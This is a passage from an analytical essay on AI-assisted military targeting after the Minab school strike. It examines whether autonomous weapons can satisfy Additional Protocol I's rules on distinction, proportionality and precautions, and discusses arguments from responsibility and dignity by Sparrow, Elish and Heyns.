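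It remains unknown whether the strike would have happened without AI. The wrong label and the order for an overwhelming opening attack would both have existed anyway, and American forces have made terrible misidentifications using older methods, as in 1988, when the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. But without Maven, planners might not have got through 1,000 targets in the same time, and a slower campaign might have left Minab for another day, with a chance to check the target again. The published accounts rely on officials whose report nobody outside the government can read. They establish that overreliance on AI was one contributing cause, but not that it was the decisive one.

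None of this settles who is legally to blame. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September the United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime and had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. News reports differ on which crime the mission identified. Torpey and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* report that it was an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes reports that it was directing an attack at a civilian object.

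### Whether more AI would have caught the error

Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson from Minab and want more AI in the process. They hope for an automated check against public maps, which would probably have found this school. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Torpey reports that the new functions have already caught some anomalies, but the source is a person familiar with Palantir's work and no figures have been published.

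The reply is strong for mistakes of this type, because public data are independent of the military database and supply the missing condition with little effort. In an invented example, a list of 1,000 fixed targets contains ten mistakes. The checking program flags eight of them and 10% of the 990 correct targets, 107 flags in all. At half an hour each, reviewers could check the flags in about 54 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. A commander with only 54 hours of review time should certainly want the program.

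But two mistakes remain among the 893 unflagged targets. If the staff treat unflagged targets as cleared and stop checking them, as some seem to have done with Maven, they will miss both. The program will also do worse where public data are thin. It might flag seven or eight mistakes in ten in a city with good maps, but only three in ten in a rural district where few buildings are listed online. In that district, staff who used to catch half the mistakes by hand would catch fewer if they let the program replace their own review. The program is safest as an addition to that review, with reviewers also checking a random sample of unflagged targets so that the force can find out what the program misses.

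Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If a reviewer agrees that a building is a school but nobody changes the record, the building may appear on the next target list. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that past casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies current tasks can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them.

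A flag must also reach somebody who has the power to stop the strike. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 had in effect raised one seven years before the attack, but it never reached the people who prepared the strike. An automated warning could also go unnoticed if it is just another coloured icon on the screen during an operation with 1,000 targets a day. A force could prevent this by suspending any target with an unresolved flag until a named officer has recorded why it is safe to proceed. In the invented case, that rule would delay 99 correct targets as well as the eight wrong ones, and a commander under orders to overwhelm the enemy on the first day would be tempted to switch it off.

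## Whether machines can apply the law of war

The United Nations mission that investigated Minab judged the strike by rules that governments wrote for human planners. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that a machine could never follow those rules, and that any attack a machine decides on is therefore unlawful. The United States and several legal scholars reply that the rules bind the people who use a machine, so the machine itself doesn't have to follow them.

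### What the treaty requires, and whom it binds

The main text is Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 1977). Four of its articles matter most here.

- Article 48 contains the basic rule of distinction, which applies at all times and to objects as well as people.
- Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", in the wording that Crimes of War's *Art 51* reproduces. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that nobody has aimed at a specific military objective, attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit, and disproportionate attacks.
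- Article 52 sets two tests for a military objective. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. If there is doubt about the use of a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, attackers must presume that it is civilian.
- Article 57, which Queguiner takes as the primary source on precautions, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose the weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack.

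By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey are not parties either. So none of the three governments that went to war in February 2026 is a party.

Only custom binds these states on the points the protocol covers. Custom is general practice that states accept as law. The jurist Pocar explains that a customary rule continues to exist separately even when a treaty repeats it word for word. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), a reply to Human Rights Watch, Michael Schmitt, who taught at the US Naval War College, treats the core of all four articles as custom that binds the United States.

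Some details are less settled. The United States accepts Article 52's definition of a military objective but extends it to things that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports. Experts also disagree over whether the presumption about houses and schools is customary law. Anyone who programs a weapon to apply the law would have to choose between these readings, and allied forces could lawfully make different choices.

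### The argument against delegation

In its simplest form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The rules require evaluative judgement in context, not just measurement.
2. Only humans can make such judgements.
3. Attacks that machines decide on are therefore unlawful.

Human Rights Watch made a similar argument in *Losing Humanity* (2012), the report that Schmitt was answering. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) makes a more careful case for the first premise. It says the legal categories of combatant and military objective call for "context-specific and values-based assessments" that no formula can fully capture. Before the weapons talks of November 2026, the UN human rights office raised concerns about whether machines could make the complex assessments the law requires, Anews reported.

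These premises support the conclusion only under the unstated assumption that no human has made the necessary judgement before the machine acts. The premises are also stronger for some rules than for others.

### Distinction

Distinction probably doesn't require much evaluation when the targets are tanks, radars or warships. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of autonomous weapons, describes telling such equipment from civilian objects as largely a matter of object recognition. The ICRC agrees that the status of this equipment depends less on context. A sensor may still mistake a bulldozer for a tank, but that is a failure of accuracy, which engineers can measure.

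With people, much more depends on context. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and soldiers may attack him while he does so. If he is stealing for personal gain, he remains protected. The rule depends on his intent, but a camera would record the same act in both cases, and a sentry might not be able to tell the difference either.

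The arguments are more evenly balanced on whether machines can recognise surrender. Article 41 protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* takes this to mean that an attacker doesn't have to work out what a soldier privately intends. Soldiers surrender through visible acts, such as laying down their weapons and raising their hands. Machines can recognise these patterns, and some existing platforms already have this ability.

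The ICRC points out that no single gesture has an agreed meaning. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. A sensor may also struggle to distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle from one about to shoulder it. These difficulties are serious, but they are limits of present technology. If tests showed that a weapon recognised surrender as reliably as infantry do, it would be hard to maintain that only humans can do it.

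The law also protects soldiers whom an attacker should recognise as too badly wounded to defend themselves. This depends on what the attacker can see. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* contrasts infantry clearing a trench, who may have to spare a man they can see is helpless, with a helicopter crew who cannot tell whether he is. It relies on the Rendulic rule, named after a German general whom an American tribunal tried after the Second World War. Under this rule, courts judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time.

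That defence is fair for the helicopter crew but weaker for a drone with a poor camera, because the force chose the camera and Article 57 covers the choice of weapons. If a better sensor was feasible, the force can't defend itself by pointing to what the drone failed to detect. The ICRC adds that using swarms of weapons that cannot recognise helpless soldiers could amount to denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

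Attackers are rarely certain that a target is lawful, and Schmitt argues that the law tolerates doubt up to the point where a reasonable attacker would hesitate. He suggests that software could estimate the likelihood that a person is a lawful target. Evidence that the person is a child would lower the estimate, and evidence that he has just launched a missile would raise it. Schmitt concedes that such a program would be very hard to write, and he leaves human operators to decide how much doubt is acceptable, because a fierce battle justifies more doubt than a quiet district does.

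### Proportionality

The case for evaluative judgement is strongest for the proportionality rule, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. The advantage of destroying a target also changes during a war. In Schmitt's example, an attack on a command post would kill five civilians. Destroying the post offers more advantage early in the conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat, so the same five deaths could be excessive later.

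Armed forces already use algorithms to estimate civilian harm, which is one side of the proportionality comparison. The other side is military advantage, which Schmitt thought in 2013 that machines were unlikely to be able to assess soon. AI has improved much since then, and a current model could probably give a plausible account of what destroying a bridge would achieve. But a better forecast wouldn't settle how many civilian deaths destroying the bridge would justify. Engineers can check whether a weapon has correctly identified a tank, but proportionality judgements have no agreed correct answers to check against. Engineers could only compare a model's judgements with those of experienced commanders, who often disagree.

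To get around this problem, Schmitt suggests that a person decide in advance how much civilian harm would generally be proportionate in an attack on one tank, and set that as the maximum. This maximum would have to be very conservative, and operators would adjust it as the war changed. The weapon might raise the limit if it found a concentration of tanks, or lower it if a tank was heading away from the front.

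This scheme is compatible with the premise that only humans can make the judgement, because a person weighs civilian lives against military advantage when setting the limit, and the machine applies the result. The danger is that the limit will outlast the reasons for it. If a commander accepts one civilian death per tank during an enemy offensive, and the enemy abandons the offensive overnight, the weapon will keep applying that limit until somebody changes the setting.

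Crootof (2015) concludes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality* that the crucial question is how best to regulate the use of these weapons, not whether they are unlawful in themselves. Schmitt's scheme supports that conclusion, because the scheme could be lawful for an hour and unlawful a day later even if the weapon did not change.

### Precautions

The duty to take precautions continues after an attack begins. The ICRC argues that instructions issued beforehand are not enough, because attackers must still do everything feasible to cancel the attack if the facts change.

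A machine can cancel an attack in response to changes that its designers foresaw and its sensors can detect. It could abort if a radar stopped transmitting or if a second sensor detected a bus, and it might react faster than any operator. The claim that only humans can cancel an attack is therefore false in such cases. It is much more plausible for a ceasefire, or for a barracks that has filled with refugees since the last survey, because a person with a radio could learn of either, but a weapon that senses only heat and shape could not.

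Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel an attack when a mistake "becomes apparent", without specifying to whom. The duties to take constant care and to verify targets conflict with the argument that nobody broke the rule if nobody was watching and no sensor registered the refugees. That argument would also reward attackers for not looking. The ICRC also rejects the excuse that a weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If an attacker could feasibly use another weapon that would allow an operator to intervene and reduce civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to use it.

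Schmitt considers this choice between weapons the key to the controversy. On his reading, a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would achieve the same result with less civilian harm and no significant risk to its operator. But the rule can also favour autonomous weapons. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for the Geneva talks, suggests that a weapon able to target enemy forces entering an area might be more discriminating than a minefield or an artillery barrage. Using it might then be a precaution the commander ought to take.

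### Duties for people, not machines

The American paper mainly argues that the law imposes duties on combatants, not machines. A commander can satisfy distinction by intending to attack only military objectives and using a weapon that reliably hits them. She can satisfy proportionality by judging that the risk to civilians from activating it is not excessive. The paper's example is an active protection system, which shoots down incoming rockets. The commander who switches it on knows what kind of target it will hit, but not which rocket. In a later submission (2024), the United States maintained that existing law already provides the framework of prohibitions and regulations these weapons need.

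Schmitt supports this view by distinguishing unlawful weapons from unlawful uses. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991 were too inaccurate to use against cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians might be lawful against tanks in a remote desert. A weapon with the same defect would be unlawful in itself if its makers intended it to attack people in cities.

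The ICRC accepts more of this than the public dispute suggests. It too holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon. If so, a machine never decides on an attack in the legal sense, and the conclusion of the argument against delegation is wrong as stated. A narrower claim still holds: a person who activates a weapon without being able to judge what it may strike has not made the judgement the law requires.

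The two sides also disagree over what a person must know about the weapon. The ICRC wants users to be able to understand, predict and explain its effects, and considers many weapons that use machine learning unlikely to meet this standard. The United States puts more emphasis on tested reliability. The ICRC's worry is well founded for a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because earlier tests would no longer describe it. If the software stays fixed, a commander could know that it makes one mistake in 1,000 without knowing why. That figure would justify relying on the weapon only in conditions similar to those of the tests, so she would still need to understand which changes in weather, terrain or enemy behaviour might affect the weapon's performance.

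The ICRC's paper does not cover decision-support software, but the American one does. According to that paper, whether it is lawful to rely on an automated assessment depends on the software's rate of false alarms, the weight the operator gives to other evidence and the urgency of the decision. By those criteria, a hasty check is much harder to excuse when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years than when it is a rocket already in the air.

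### How far in advance a person may judge

Both sides accept that people can judge an attack before they know exactly what the weapon will hit. Governments and experts disagree about how much may legally change between the judgement and the strike, as part of a wider dispute over what existing law requires (SIPRI, 2021).

Under the ICRC's rule, each attack begins when the user activates the weapon, so the user must allow at that moment for every reasonably foreseeable change before the strike. The United States argues that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one. The US view gives a commander more room to assess an operation as a whole, but it leaves unclear who makes the legal judgement if the attack starts hours after activation with nobody watching.

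Both sides cite landmines. The United States notes that a commander may lawfully mine a mountain pass against tanks without knowing which tank will arrive. The ICRC responds with the history of mine treaties. A 1996 protocol applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment a force lays a mine, and requires measures such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active. Most governments later decided that these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them. The comparison supports the American claim that a commander can make the necessary judgements in advance, but it also shows that governments have found the general rules too loose for weapons that are triggered some time after they are put in place.

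### One radar and three time limits

In a hypothetical case, aircraft will cross 20 square kilometres of farmland during the next two hours, and an enemy mobile radar threatens them. The commander sets up a ground launcher that holds one munition and will fire it, without further approval, at any radar of that type that transmits inside the area. Fresh images show the radar in an empty field. Its crew move it about once every six hours, and one in ten of their usual positions is beside homes, where a strike would kill ten civilians. The commander would accept one civilian death to protect the aircraft, but considers ten excessive.

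If the crew move at random times and choose each new position independently, the chance that the radar is beside homes after *t* hours is

0.1 × (1 − e^(−*t*/6))

| Launcher active for | Chance that the radar is beside homes at the end | Expected civilian deaths if it strikes then |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten minutes | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| Two hours | 2.8% | 0.3 |
| Two days | 10% | 1 |

Distinction treats these cases alike, because an enemy military radar is a military objective in all of them. Proportionality separates them, but the result depends on how the commander applies it. If she considers only the average risk, even the two-day setting seems acceptable, because the expected number of deaths never exceeds one. If she must be sure that every possible strike would be lawful, even ten minutes is too long, because there is a small chance of a strike that kills ten people.

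Neither method is satisfactory by itself. The law does not demand absolute certainty of any other weapon, and the ICRC asks only for a reasonable degree of certainty about a weapon's effects. The commander has that for ten minutes, because she has seen the radar and the field, and both will very probably stay as they are for that long.

Two hours is defensible if the commander takes further precautions. An officer should watch the radar and be able to disarm the launcher if the crew drive towards the homes. If she could easily provide such an officer and doesn't, she has not done everything feasible, even though the average risk is low.

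The two-day setting fails mainly because its justification does not last two days. The ICRC allows an attacker to judge the value of destroying one radar as part of a larger air attack, but these aircraft will have left after two hours. From then on, the commander must justify the risk by whatever smaller advantage remains. Her images will also have lost nearly all their value. After two days the risk is 10%, the same as if she had never looked at the field, so she is no longer judging a particular attack.

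She could instead take new images every two hours and reactivate the launcher only if the radar was still away from the homes. This would keep the risk below 3%, and Article 57 requires it if it is feasible. If the missiles the radar guides would shoot down her surveillance drones, she could have a good reason to act on older images, but not to leave the launcher on after the aircraft have gone.

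How long a judgement remains valid depends on how quickly the relevant facts change and whether someone can withdraw the decision when they do, so no fixed number of hours would suit every case. If the crew moved every half-hour, ten minutes would carry the same risk as two hours does here. In a desert with no homes, two days might be acceptable.

### The Martens clause

Some critics argue that autonomous weapons could be unlawful even if their users complied with all these rules. They rely on the Martens clause, which the Russian delegate Martens proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899. The later version in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers.

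Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that lawyers who review new weapons should test them against the Martens Clause, and the ICRC's guide to such reviews takes the same position. If the clause is binding on its own, widespread revulsion at machines that kill people might be enough to make them unlawful.

Schmitt reads the clause as a failsafe for gaps in the law. He argues that treaties and custom now cover weapons so thoroughly that the clause is very unlikely to prohibit a weapon that satisfies all the other rules. The disagreement is partly over what counts as a gap. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but Additional Protocol I covers attacks with any weapon.

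The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons offers some support to each side. The court recognised the Martens clause as customary law and called it an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology. But it did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance, although few weapons have troubled the public conscience more. That makes it hard to argue that the clause by itself bans autonomous weapons.

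Public conscience is also difficult to establish. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews. The vote is evidence of wide concern, but it does not show that those governments think the clause already prohibits the weapons. The clause is more persuasive as a guide where the existing rules leave room for judgement, such as how much doubt an attacker may accept about whether a soldier is surrendering.

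## The moral objections from responsibility and dignity

Some critics think autonomous weapons would be wrong even if the law allowed them. One objection is that nobody could fairly be held responsible when such a weapon wrongfully kills someone. Another is that a machine should never make the decision to kill a person, however accurate it is.

### Sparrow's argument

The best-known version of the responsibility objection comes from Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under AI control that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned. It bombs them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it here. His argument runs as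 follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, the candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
3. None of them can fairly bear responsibility.
4. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Sparrow gives a moral and a practical reason for the first premise. The moral reason is that an army that kills without anyone answering for it treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead deserve to know who was responsible and why. The practical reason is that courts could not prosecute war crimes if nobody could identify the culprits, which would have disastrous effects on how armies fight. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame. A weapon fails his condition only if its nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone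 responsible.

The practical reason is weaker if a weapon kills far fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaces would, because courts punish war crimes largely to prevent more of them. The moral reason does not depend on numbers, so a father whose daughter died in one of the few mistaken strikes would still deserve an explanation. But an explanation does not always require a culprit. An investigator could tell him that the software mistook a school bus for a rocket launcher, that tests on 5,000 vehicles had not revealed the fault, and which official decided that those tests were enough. That would give him much of what Sparrow thinks relatives deserve, even if nobody went to prison. The first premise is therefore more convincing if it requires only that somebody answer for each death, not that somebody be guilty of it.

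### The programmer, the machine and the commander

Sparrow would blame programmers who were negligent but excuses the rest for two reasons. First, they may have warned the buyer about a limitation, in which case whoever uses the weapon anyway takes on the responsibility. Second, a system that learns from experience may make choices its designers could neither predict nor control. He compares blaming the designers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

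A warning excuses the maker only if it reaches people who can act on it. Some of the staff who prepared the Minab strike, for example, had apparently expected Palantir's software to catch old records. The comparison with parents is weak for most weapons, because a manufacturer can test its product on thousands of cases, stop it from learning after delivery, or refuse to sell it. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, raised a more practical difficulty in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. So many people help build these weapons that probably none of them understands how all the parts interact, and victims would have to sue in a foreign country, often without the money to do it.

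The machine itself is easier to rule out as the responsible party. Sparrow argues that punishment must make the offender suffer, in a way that would move other people to sympathy or remorse if the offender turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person. Losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it. No present weapon comes close to being a subject of punishment in Sparrow's sense. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this problem the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

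The argument therefore depends mainly on whether the commander can be held responsible. Sparrow agrees that she can if the weapon is merely unpredictable. Artillery shells sometimes land off target, and an officer accepts that risk when she orders the battery to fire. But he thinks this changes once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because her orders then influence what it does without determining it. He compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape the commander's control but too immature to bear responsibility. It would be unfair to blame the commander for everything the weapon did, but also unfair to the people it killed if nobody were blamed.

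Sparrow admits that what it means for a machine to choose in this sense remains "somewhat mysterious", and he says existing autonomous weapons resemble other long-range weapons. His argument therefore applies to future machines with something like goals of their own, and not to a loitering munition that attacks whatever emits a certain radar signal, since a person set that criterion.

The comparison with child soldiers also suggests a way to close the gap. A commander who sends ten-year-olds into battle commits a war crime by using them at all, so a court can convict him without deciding who was to blame for each shot. Governments could similarly make it an offence to launch a weapon outside the conditions in which its makers tested it.

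### Risks that a commander knowingly takes

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander can deserve blame even in Sparrow's case, because she controlled whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that an autonomous weapon might make mistakes.

An invented example shows how far this reply goes. A munition attacks the wrong vehicle on one mission in 100, and a commander who knows this sends it on 200 missions. She should expect two wrong strikes, and the chance of at least one is

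1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

She cannot claim that the deaths surprised her, even though she could not have known which missions would go wrong. She is to blame for taking the risk unless the missions were important enough to justify it.

But the commander may not have foreseen the kind of mistake that occurs. Suppose a software update makes the munition treat ambulances with roof ladders as rocket launchers, and nobody has tested it on such an ambulance. Every driver knows that brakes can fail, but a careful driver does not deserve blame for a failure that no inspection would have revealed. Similarly, the commander must answer for her decision to launch and for the checks she made, but she is not automatically guilty of every death that follows.

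### What command responsibility requires

Criminal law can reach a commander in two ways. If she deliberately sends a weapon to attack a hospital, she commits the crime herself, and the weapon's autonomy is no defence. Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, she can also be guilty because of crimes that her subordinates commit. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court requires, in outline, that

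- forces under her effective control committed a crime
- she knew or should have known about it
- she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, or to have the offenders investigated and punished.

Command responsibility first requires that a subordinate committed a crime. A machine's error does not meet this requirement, because most war crimes require a guilty state of mind, which a machine does not have. Lawmakers could extend the rule to machines, and Heyns suggested in 2013 that they might need to amend it.

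Even then, some errors would not meet the second requirement. The ambulance strike probably would not, because neither the tests nor earlier missions had given any warning. If the commander learned of that strike and launched the same munition the next day without a correction, a prosecutor could argue that she should have known. Heyns also doubted whether commanders would understand the programming well enough to justify criminal liability.

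This leaves a real but fairly narrow gap in responsibility for errors that no reasonable test or past incident had revealed. Human error leaves a similar gap, because a pilot who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is not a war criminal either. But a court can question the pilot about what he saw and thought, while it needs records to examine a machine's error. Heyns proposed fitting autonomous weapons with recording devices and requiring a review of the footage after every lethal use.

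### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility beforehand for whatever the machine does. They call this "blank check" responsibility.

This largely answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because the person has volunteered. It might also make senior officers more careful about what they approve. But volunteering does not make anyone guilty. If a general offered to serve a stranger's sentence for murder, a court would refuse. The proposal is better suited to consequences that do not require guilt, such as resigning, explaining the strike to the families or losing a command, and without them the general would risk nothing by signing.

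Written orders can assign responsibility more precisely. The 2023 paper *Meaningful Human Command* proposes that a weapon's actions should fulfil the commander's intent closely enough to be legally attributable to her and to the state that deployed it. Investigators could compare a strike with the weapon's written control directive. If the weapon stayed within the directive, the commander would have to justify the directive. If it went outside, investigators would have reason to examine the supplier, the testers and the technicians as well as the commander.

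Sparrow does not include the state among his three candidates for responsibility, and this is the most important omission in his argument. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and Additional Protocol I can require it to pay compensation for violations. A victim's family would not have to prove which officer or engineer was at fault. Heyns thought autonomous weapons might call for more emphasis on state responsibility. He also noted that some states in the international force in Afghanistan made amends for civilian deaths even when nobody had recognised a breach of the law.

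But a state cannot be imprisoned, and it may never formally accept responsibility. The US government has not done so for the Minab strike. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* warns that fully autonomous weapons threaten the right to a remedy. That right is already fragile when a government controls the evidence and no court can compel it to pay.

### When the blame falls on the operator

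Sparrow saw that keeping a person in the loop would not fully solve the problem of responsibility. He described a fighter pilot whose display labels nearby aircraft as friends or enemies. If an AI system supplied a wrong label and the pilot fired, it would be unclear whether the pilot was responsible for the death. An inquiry might blame the pilot anyway.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

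One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged it. Managers had also ignored persistent trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

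Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a recoverable stall. It hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. News reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot was working correctly as long as it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots had failed.

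Madeleine Clare Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how common the pattern is. The operators did make serious mistakes, and she objects to how much of the blame they received. She also describes an opposite case, in which the manufacturer faced the lawsuits after the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months on it before the accidents became public. Her paper is about public perceptions rather than legal liability, though she expects perceptions to influence the law.

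The supervisor of twelve drones in the earlier example could easily become a moral crumple zone. Anyone reading the log would see that she had a chance to stop each wrong strike and did not. The drones, like the autopilot, would have performed as designed. But whoever gave her far more proposals than she could check had made most of those mistakes unavoidable before her shift began.

A single strike can produce both problems. A court may find that nobody committed a crime, and the army may dismiss the operator but keep the arrangement that caused the mistake.

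### Commanders under the revised doctrine

The April 2026 targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible whatever automated tool they use, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) explains that existing law also makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI can be used. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate around the end of April that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions.

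The doctrine meets part of Sparrow's demand because it identifies who must answer for a strike. But it cannot make that person guilty of a crime. If the munition destroyed the ambulance and the commander could not have known about the fault, the commander would still lack the knowledge required for guilt. The doctrine is most useful for inquiries and discipline, where a commander may have to answer for poor preparation without having committed a crime.

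Naming the commander might also protect junior operators from blame, but it could turn her into the crumple zone instead. American aviation rules make a pilot "directly responsible" for an aircraft and the "final authority" over it, and Elish argues that responsibility stayed with pilots even as software took over much of the control. A commander could be in the same position if headquarters required her to use a targeting program, kept its error rates from her and demanded 1,000 targets in a day. Her responsibility would be fair only if the force let her see the test results, slow the pace and refuse the tool, and if any officer who overruled her on these had to answer for the consequences. The passages Bloomberg quoted do not include such guarantees.

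### The dignity argument

Heyns would object to autonomous weapons even if someone could be held responsible for every death. In his 2013 report he argued that a human being has to make the decision to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each life lost, whether an enemy soldier's or a civilian's. He called this an overriding consideration, meaning that if machines should not make this decision, no degree of accuracy could justify letting them. He observed that sports officials use machines to judge whether a ball was out, but societies do not let machines give verdicts in court.

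Heyns also drew on Peter Asaro, who argues that the law of war implicitly requires a human to make the decision to kill, and that a killing decided on by a machine is inherently arbitrary. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns connected the argument with African human rights law and maintained that full autonomy should be forbidden even if machines became better than people at targeting. Partly for similar reasons, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people in *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation*.

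Artillery is a difficult case for this argument. Suppose a battery shells an enemy company in a wood, and one of the dead is a cook. The officer who gave the order weighed the company, the wood and the risk to a nearby farm, but nobody considered the cook as an individual. If dignity requires a person to weigh each life individually, it condemns this attack and most other shelling and bombing. Sparrow later argued in *Robots and Respect* that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones in the attitude they convey, because they fail to show respect for the enemy or even show disrespect. A 2016 reply with the same main title calls this distinction illusory.

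The officer who shells the wood and a commander who sends an autonomous munition to attack soldiers there have both decided to kill people in it, so a defender of the dignity argument cannot distinguish the two cases by that decision alone. The difference is that the shell kills the cook because of where he is, while the munition selects him because he matches a description. Some people find it degrading for a machine to sort human beings this way, and that reaction deserves weight. It is less clear that shelling the cook is more respectful, especially since the shell would also kill a civilian standing beside him whom the munition might have spared.

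The ban on landmines gives the argument more support. Heyns included machines' lack of moral judgement among the reasons for it. Most governments have joined a treaty that bans mines set off by a person but not those set off only by a vehicle, which is roughly where a rule based on dignity would draw the line. Their main reason, though, was the harm to civilians. The treaty shows that governments can agree on such a line, but not that they accepted Heyns's reason for it.

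In long-range bombing, planners may estimate that 12 people will die in a building without knowing anything else about them. Even this limited consideration can lead a commander to call off the attack. Other human decisions can involve less. If the Israeli officers' disputed account of Lavender is right, a person approved each target with very little of the deliberation Heyns wants. His argument therefore counts against hasty human approval as well as autonomy, and less against an autonomous weapon whose user has carefully studied who is likely to be in the area.

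### If machines made fewer mistakes

The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) takes from the ICRC a division between objections that depend on the limits of technology and ethical objections that do not. A machine that made fewer mistakes than people would weaken the first group. (The next section examines whether machines are likely to do so.)

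The responsibility objection would still apply, but with less force. In an interview published by the Global Campus of Human Rights, a speaker guessed that people make mistakes 40% of the time and computers 10%, and asked what should happen about the 10%. At those rates, leaving the decisions to people would mean 30 more mistaken attacks in every 100 for the sake of having someone to blame. That is not justified if the state can answer for the machines' ten mistakes, compensate the families and correct the software. The objection is much stronger against a government that will do none of this, even if the software improves.

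Elish's problem could get worse as machines improve. She cites research showing that pilots generally become less aware of their situation as automation increases, and that their skills fade with disuse. A supervisor whose drones make one mistake a month might be less ready to stop it than one whose drones make a mistake every hour. Investigators might also be slower to suspect a machine that is nearly always right.

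The dignity objection would still apply however accurate autonomous weapons became. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* recommends it to campaigners partly because it is less open to "technological fixes" than the argument that these weapons cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. But if the weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, banning them to protect dignity could lead to more civilian deaths.

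A force could avoid much of that cost by letting the machine veto a strike but not start one. Suppose people would wrongly approve strikes on eight of 100 civilians and the machine on two. If their mistakes were independent and a strike needed approval from both, the expected number of wrong strikes would be

100 × 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.16

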